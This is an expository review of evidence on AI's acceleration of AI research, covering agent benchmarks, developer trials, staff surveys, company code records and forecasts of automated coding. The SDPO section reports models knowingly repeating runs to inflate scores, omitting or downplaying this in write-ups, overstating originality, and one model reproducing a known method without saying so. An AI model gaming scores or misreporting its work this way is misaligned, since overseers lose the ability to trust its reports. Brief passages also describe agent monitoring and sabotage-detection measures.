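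The NanoGPT speedrun leaves more to the agent. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models worked alone on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had eight H200 chips, no internet access and up to about eight days. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. The best agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps and so closed

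(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) ≈ 82%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came second with 54%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same good ideas, but the weaker ones often gave up on an idea after a single bad run or rejected it because of bugs in their own code. Grok 4.5 rejected one useful technique twice because of such bugs. The stronger models repeated borderline experiments and went back to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. Judgement therefore made a large difference, even though every run ended with an exact score.

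The human record is hard to match because it includes the work of many contributors who could read each other's code. But Prime Intellect told the agents that a better method existed. It also started most models several times and continued the most promising attempt, so 82% is Fable 5's best result rather than its typical one.

### A safety problem with a score

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, namely how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

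(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak model does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 75% would recover three quarters of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97% using about $18,000 of computing and 800 combined hours of work. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with each other.

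Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as much working time. Nobody knows how much the researchers would have recovered in ten weeks. This difference matters for comparing research ability, though it might not matter to a company, which can run many agents at once and get the answer sooner.

People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells, possibly because agents that try many methods against the same score will find some that suit that test. At a company, a researcher would still have to work out which of the successful methods are worth trying on a larger model.

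### Choosing and interpreting experiments

In October 2026, P-Zero Research published *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test that tries to measure research taste separately from coding. P-Zero's early results had led Lifland to raise his estimate of how fast AI acquires research taste. In the test, a person or model describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the result. This repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

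Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on eight tasks, such as choosing training data and modelling human preferences. They recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. They calculated how much less computing a model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

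A compute multiplier of 2.3 is like having 2.3 times as much time on the same chip. It doesn't mean that a company's research would go 2.3 times as fast, because people also need time for other work and the tasks are much smaller than the projects at a leading AI company.

The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025. But their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. A likely reason is that scores rise slowly towards the end of a run, so a slightly better approach can reach the expert's final score many hours earlier.

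The choice between these trends affects forecasts a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster one into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better research taste alone could sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in large-scale research as on their tasks.

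Their tasks also give a quick and reliable score after each experiment, which most research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be confident of the drop, and the comparison also put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score visible.

To see how original the work was, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 20% adjusted a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. So the lack of invention doesn't distinguish AI from people here, and a few days with one chip may not be long enough for either to invent much.

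The best experts handled random variation better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. These experts first measured how much the score changed between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that.

Anthropic tested a similar kind of judgement using 129 moments from real sessions in which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to each of these moments and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, in 51% of the comparisons. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

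These percentages can't show that Claude chooses better than researchers in general, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. If that figure also holds for Mythos Preview, it would win more than half of all comparisons only if the researchers' choices were poor at least two thirds of the time:

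0.64x + 0.20(1 − x) = 0.50, so x ≈ 0.68

Anthropic uses the first set mainly to compare models with each other, and the selection matters less for that purpose. The rise from 51% to 64% is about 17 more wins, which is probably a real improvement, though a modest one for so small a sample. A greater weakness is that nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew that the researcher's choice had gone badly but could only guess how Claude's suggestion would have turned out.

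### Judging whole projects

The models do worse when choosing between whole projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare research proposals and kept 92 pairs on which people were likely to agree. They estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, that result is barely distinguishable from luck. The test measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

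In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and checked how closely these matched papers published in 2026. The models anticipated broad directions about as well as human researchers did but were far worse at anticipating specific approaches. This method is biased against good ideas that nobody else had, but a model with strong research taste should still predict some of the approaches that researchers found worth pursuing.

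*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political economy: the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI tested whether AI could carry a project from the first idea to a working method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which was based on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one.

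Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its technique slowed training, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical runs until one happened to score well. After correcting for both, Epoch AI credited Sol with 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to the full version of the study (Owen, 2026). Owen and Bye treat that result as a failure to improve anything.

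Both models' reasoning shows that they knew the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the runs only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both write-ups also overstated how original and useful their methods were. A researcher would have to check all of this work, and so would lose much of the time saved by delegating it.

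Prime Intellect's rules for its speedrun had prevented the same trick. An agent could claim a record only if the average of eight runs, with random settings it couldn't change, beat the target by a safe margin. An unreliable report does less harm where people can write rules like these in advance.

Epoch AI then tested newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original method, and Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper's text. So the models had trouble making a known method work, not just coming up with ideas.

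SDPO is a harsh standard, however, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, which most research projects don't produce. No human researcher attempted the task with the same 3,000 hours, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a person would have done better than Sol. In this one case, the two models did not produce a successful innovation on demand.

### Open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to aim for. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for data tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for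 running the AI model, and separate credit for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had done the engineering almost entirely by themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing their computing setup. Their first ideas were also good, and the reviewers recognised several as similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, rejected them when the results were poor, and settled for something weaker.

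The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their AI reviewers repeatedly told them their papers were not good enough and pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

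Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Agents using older models, such as GPT-5, had similar problems in experiments with *InnovatorBench*, a set of 20 AI research tasks. They were impatient and managed their resources badly.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been biased against a different approach. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But the agents' papers scored well below the borderline, and the agents' own AI reviewers also rated them as weak.

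In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan, two of the study's leaders, acknowledge that they are known for doubting predictions of explosive AI progress. They invited collaborators with other views and published the reviews. The study covered only two research questions, so it is better evidence of how agents fail than of how often they fail.

### Epoch AI's own work

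Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular work, which includes planning research projects and non-research tasks such as graphic design. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, Hong gave Fable 5.2 about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The best score therefore rose by about 17 percentage points in under a month, though the grading may not have been equally strict both times.

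Even Fable 5.2 fell short of the standard for employees on every task, since a report can meet most of the criteria and still miss its main point. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to detect when a first attempt needs improving.

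### Why the same models succeed and fail

Opus 5.5 outdid experts on TasteVal at about the same time as Epoch AI concluded that AI was far from automating AI research. It would be natural to suspect that the groups tested different models, but several models took part in more than one of the experiments:

| Model | Improving a given score | Finding a new method or judging research |
|---|---|---|
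| Claude Opus 4.8 | TasteVal: compute multiplier of 0.84 against the best expert | Kirgis and colleagues: both papers rejected |
| Claude Fable 5 | Prime Intellect: 82% of the gap to the human record | Owen: 2% of SDPO's gain; Baig and colleagues: 60% agreement, against 77% for people |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prime Intellect: 36% of the gap | Owen and Bye: 15% of SDPO's gain; Kirgis and colleagues: nearly all the same failures as Opus 4.8 |

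Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best expert when it got a reliable score after every experiment, but it chose poor evidence and stopped too early when it had to decide for itself what evidence would settle a question. With a score, the agent can see when an idea has failed and when the work is good enough, two things it judged badly without one.

A score alone is not enough, though, because the SDPO experiment also had one. In the speedrun, Fable 5 could make progress by adding up many small improvements. To match SDPO, it needed one substantial improvement over an already strong method, and repeated small adjustments mostly produced noise. AI therefore seems to do best where a computer can check the result quickly and the gains come in small steps.

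The scenarios are right that engineering is ahead of judgement, but research taste appears to be less of a single skill than they assume. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2's research taste is below average for OpenBrain's scientists. Opus 5.5 is already better than that at designing experiments for a well-defined problem, since TasteVal compares it with the best of about three experts per task. The available tests suggest that models are much weaker at choosing problems and recognising when their own conclusions are unsound. Their engineering is also uneven, as the failed attempts to reproduce SDPO show.

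How much this profile would speed up a company's research depends on how much of the work resembles the speedrun. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to quickly make existing systems more efficient but doubt that this kind of improvement can lead to explosive progress, whereas Favaro and Clark think such improvements already account for most progress. These experiments can't settle the disagreement, because they cover only a few of the more than sixty tasks that Epoch AI lists as part of AI development. None of them had an AI decide whether a promising result justified a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

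## Measured and reported speed-ups at work

At AI companies, people and AI do research together, so tests of AI working alone capture only part of its effect on research. Randomised trials, staff surveys and company records can show how much AI helps people at work, but their results differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

### Randomised trials

The most careful evidence comes from open-source software. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe a METR trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add in projects they already worked on, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip,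 the developers could not make AI look more productive by splitting the work into smaller tasks.

The developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, so they seem to have misjudged the effect of AI rather than the relative difficulty of the tasks.

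These developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They already knew most of what AI could tell them, and it often missed things that only regular contributors knew. They accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. Screen recordings show that when using AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Becker and colleagues caution that AI might save a lot of time on a small new project or for someone who doesn't know the code.

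METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The table converts the results that METR (2026) published in February to speeds, where 1 means AI made no difference.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Speed with AI | Confidence interval for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
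| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both results from the second trial are compatible with no speed-up, but METR thinks they underestimate the speed-up. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours alone but that AI could finish in two.

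Leaving a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up out of a trial can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has 40 hours of work, including one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to 2. If AI makes the remaining work only 1.04 times as fast, the whole job takes about 21 hours, which is 1.9 times as fast as without AI. A trial that excluded the 20-hour task would measure a speed-up of only 1.04 times.

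METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. But METR notes that the missing tasks and people seem to be a minority, which limits the error.

The tasks that developers did submit provide some support for METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to help with most. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. These gains are modest, but the analysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

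Neither trial took place at an AI company or included 2026 models. METR is considering using fixed tasks, or having each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit AI, but even more of them might refuse to join.

### What staff report

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. In Anthropic's staff surveys about seven months earlier, the figure was about 1.25 times.

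Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. Its surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, so it is uncertain how the gain changed between the two figures. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic nevertheless relied mainly on one of these surveys, with 16 respondents, when it judged in February whether Opus 4.6 could automate research jobs.

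Answers also depend on whether people think about speed or value. AI can quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a researcher days, but the project may hardly need one. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the fixes did not save the company four years of planned work.

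METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. One version asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

METR examined seven people who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and more than a third of the sample were academics or PhD students, so the results may not apply to AI companies.

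The 2025 trial suggests how large the error in such estimates can be. Developers thought tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI when they actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their estimated fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. But they have more experience with AI and much better models, so their error could be quite different.

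Ryan Greenblatt has privately estimated that AI speeds up AI research labour as a whole by a factor of about 1.7. This is lower than most estimates for coding, as one would expect, because researchers also spend time thinking, planning and discussing, and AI helps less with those tasks.

### Company records

Records of how much code AI writes don't depend on people's estimates of their own speed. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. By September the share was over 90%, according to an Infobae report on the company's October securities filing. Google has reported that AI generates half of its new code.

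The share of code that AI writes does not show how much faster people work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If the engineer now writes 10 and AI writes 90, AI's share is 90% and the total hasn't changed. If the engineer still writes 100 and AI adds 900, AI's share is also 90%, but the total is ten times as large.

Anthropic also tracks the amount of code per engineer, which was flat from 2021 to 2024. It reached 2.5 times that level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. In the third quarter, it was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to the securities filing. Anthropic calls even the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

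There is less evidence for OpenAI, whose count of agent-workdays measures how long its agents run. Epoch AI therefore studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. However, a contributor may submit several days' work at once, and the times are AI estimates for a single project.

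In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure how much of the company's research and development Claude does, not just how much of the coding. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, office chat and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was.

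The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works entirely on its own. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

The change since February is too large to dismiss, but the level is uncertain because Claude rated its own role. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure how much time it saves. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real gain could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking its output.

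### From more code to more research

| Evidence | What it compares | Ratio with AI to without |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial | Speed on tasks that developers agreed to do either way | 1.04 and 1.22 |
| METR's survey | Value of work, by workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 |
| METR's survey | Speed of work, by workers' own estimates | 3 |
| Greenblatt's estimate | Productivity of all AI research labour | 1.7 |
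| Anthropic's survey | Output on usual projects, by researchers' own estimates | 4 |
| Anthropic's records, second quarter of 2026 | Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | 8 |

These figures can all be roughly right, since AI can write eight times as much code without making a researcher eight times as productive. Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold increase implies, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. Suppose a researcher used to spend half of their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else. In a standard economic formula, output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code:

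√8 ≈ 2.8

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa varied how easily it can do so, measured by the elasticity of substitution σ, and the answer hardly changed:

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

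If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less time coding. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding far more productive, and that speed-up would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for the other work, researchers will code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount of code.

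But the calculation counts new lines of code the same as old ones, and AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. If AI makes Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long, the middle of that range, the increase in useful code is about 4.4-fold and the researcher's gain falls to about 2.1. Researchers may also produce code they barely need, or spend more time coding because it is more fun now. Allowing for such problems, Kwa settles on a gain of about 2.5.

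Under the same formula, Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 would correspond to only 2.9 times as much useful code (1.7²). Nearly two thirds of Anthropic's code in the second quarter would then have added nothing to its research. This is possible, but the two estimates are far apart.

Even if a figure for researchers' productivity is correct, the progress multiplier would be lower, because experiments still need computing power. Kwa cites Greenblatt's suggestion that the speed of research grows with labour to the power of 0.55. By that rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would require them to be 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's own productivity figure of 1.7 would make research only 1.3 times as fast.

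The third-quarter figure of 45 times as much code is a reason to be careful with this method. It would mean that researchers are 6.7 times as productive and that research goes 2.9 times as fast. It's hard to believe that researchers' output more than doubled in a single quarter. Either the securities filing counts code differently from the earlier figure, or much of the new code is worth very little.

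### Measures that companies could publish

Better records could replace some of these assumptions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of four kinds:

- Experiments would compare AI, people and mixed teams on research tasks, and measure how much less computing power a given level of performance requires each year. They would also test AI for misbehaviour and check whether a company's safeguards catch an AI that has instructions to sabotage research.
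- Surveys would ask staff how much AI helps them and how far it influences important decisions, such as whether to start a training run.
- Operational records would cover how researchers divide their time, how often AI's work has defects, and how often AI tries to undermine research.
- Company-wide figures would include the number of researchers, the uses of computing power, its share of research spending, and the actions that AI may take without approval.

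Records of how Anthropic's researchers now spend their time would show which row of Kwa's table is closest to the truth. If they spend 17% of it coding, extra code is a poor substitute for other work, but if they spend 95%, it is a good substitute.

The yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance comes closest to measuring software progress. If this fall sped up, a company would still have to work out whether AI was the cause. Computing's share of spending is harder to interpret because it rises both when AI replaces staff and when the company buys more chips.

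Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together. For instance, if AI took part in more of the important decisions while its work had more defects, that would be more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that companies report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

Anthropic's September measurements cover some of the same topics, including how the company uses its computing power and oversees its agents. IT之家 reports that the company's live monitoring blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent actions in August. Automated checks also flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people reviewed about 50 of the most serious. People therefore inspect very little of the agents' work through this system, but the figures don't measure how many mistakes get through.

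### Whether AI is improving faster than before

If AI is speeding up research a lot, new models should be improving faster than before. One way to check is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. A five-point gain would take about four months at the earlier rate, and Epoch AI found the result was above the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it within days, so the gain was not limited to one company.

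Leading models tend to improve in jumps, so one high score doesn't establish a new trend. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, it analysed its own version of the index, and the estimated speed-up depended heavily on when the new trend was assumed to start. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate rests mostly on a single jump to Mythos Preview.

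METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

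Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that growth on Anthropic's version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's older models were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide to real ability.

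Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A company can also speed up by hiring more researchers, running more experiments or finding a better training method, and these causes are hard to separate when they all change in the same year.

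In April, Anthropic described AI's effect as "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. In August, it told the public that research was much faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

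METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the progress multiplier. If models improve twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. If software normally contributes half of all progress, software progress must then be going 2.6 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 / 0.5 = 2.6

The multiplier would be about 1.5 with METR's low figure of 1.3 for overall progress, and 4.2 with its high figure of 3. The estimate treats AI's contribution before October 2025 as zero, and the 80% is a guess. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other AI developers move faster.

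## Forecasts of when coding will be automated, and their record

Since April 2025 the AI Futures Project has published five forecasts of when AI will take over the coding at a leading AI company. The forecast dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. The first two forecasts were for the superhuman coder, which has to match a company's best engineer at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers. From December 2025 the group mainly forecast the automated coder, which only has to replace the engineers a company already has. With Lifland's settings, the group's model puts the two milestones a year or more apart.

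### The April 2025 forecasts

Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods to estimate when AI would become a superhuman coder. One extends METR's trend in time horizons to the length a superhuman coder would need. The other starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, then adds time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work. Three forecasters from FutureSearch also made estimates, using only the second method. Everyone then adjusted their results for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

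The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| Forecast for the superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Benchmark and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Adjusted forecast, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
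| Time horizons, May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | | |
| Benchmark and gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | | |

In April, 2027 was one of the most likely years in all the models. But the adjusted medians ran from 2028 to 2033, and two of the three ranges extended past 2050.

For the first method, the forecasters had to decide what 80% time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of working time. Lifland thought six months would be enough on real work, measured by how long the best people take, but chose ten years for METR's tasks to allow for how they differ from real work.

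This large disagreement has a small effect if horizons grow faster than exponentially. The next table starts from the forecasters' figures for March 2025: an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out AI's help with research and the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
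|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 working years | 16.3 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland's requirement takes 28 months longer to reach than Jurkovic's if the doubling time stays constant, but less than eight months longer if it shrinks. Whether the doubling time shrinks matters more than which requirement is used, since it moves Lifland's date by three years.

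### A critique of the 2025 model

In mid-2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model and its code. One objection was that the faster-than-exponential curve becomes infinite after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. Another critic had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, and the median was 2035. The most likely date therefore depended very little on the evidence about today's AI.

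The rate at which doubling times shrink was therefore one of the most important numbers in the model. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed it at 10%, with no allowance for uncertainty.

titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made software progress only 3% to 30% faster. In the second method, the write-up fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation didn't use the result. The forecasters entered their own dates for matching the best people, and these differed from the fitted ones.

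To show how little METR's data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to them. Each curve had three adjustable numbers, and both fitted the 11 data points about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months then.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to correct several of them, including a widely shared graph of the scenario's time horizons that did not come from the model. But they maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility and that nobody had produced a better forecast. At first they did not expect the critique to change their median much, but they later called a significant change plausible.

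Lifland had already revised the model in May after other feedback. He used a range of values, instead of a fixed one, for how much doubling times shrink, and in many simulations growth now started out exponential and became faster than exponential later. This version moved his model medians to 2029 and 2030. titotal welcomed the added uncertainty but saw no reason for growth to make that switch partway through.

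titotal's critique is strongest on how the dates were produced. The code made them look more firmly grounded than they were, and in December 2025 the forecasters added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". It is weaker as an argument against early dates. titotal sketched six possible curves without endorsing any of them, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

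### The automated coder and the December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If such an AI arrived today, it would get as much coding done alone as the human engineers would without AI.

The milestone's definition compares two choices that no company will actually make. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that either choice could ruin a company long before the milestone has clearly been reached, so even Lifland and Kokotajlo might disagree about whether AI had reached it. The group accepted the criticism but had found every alternative worse.

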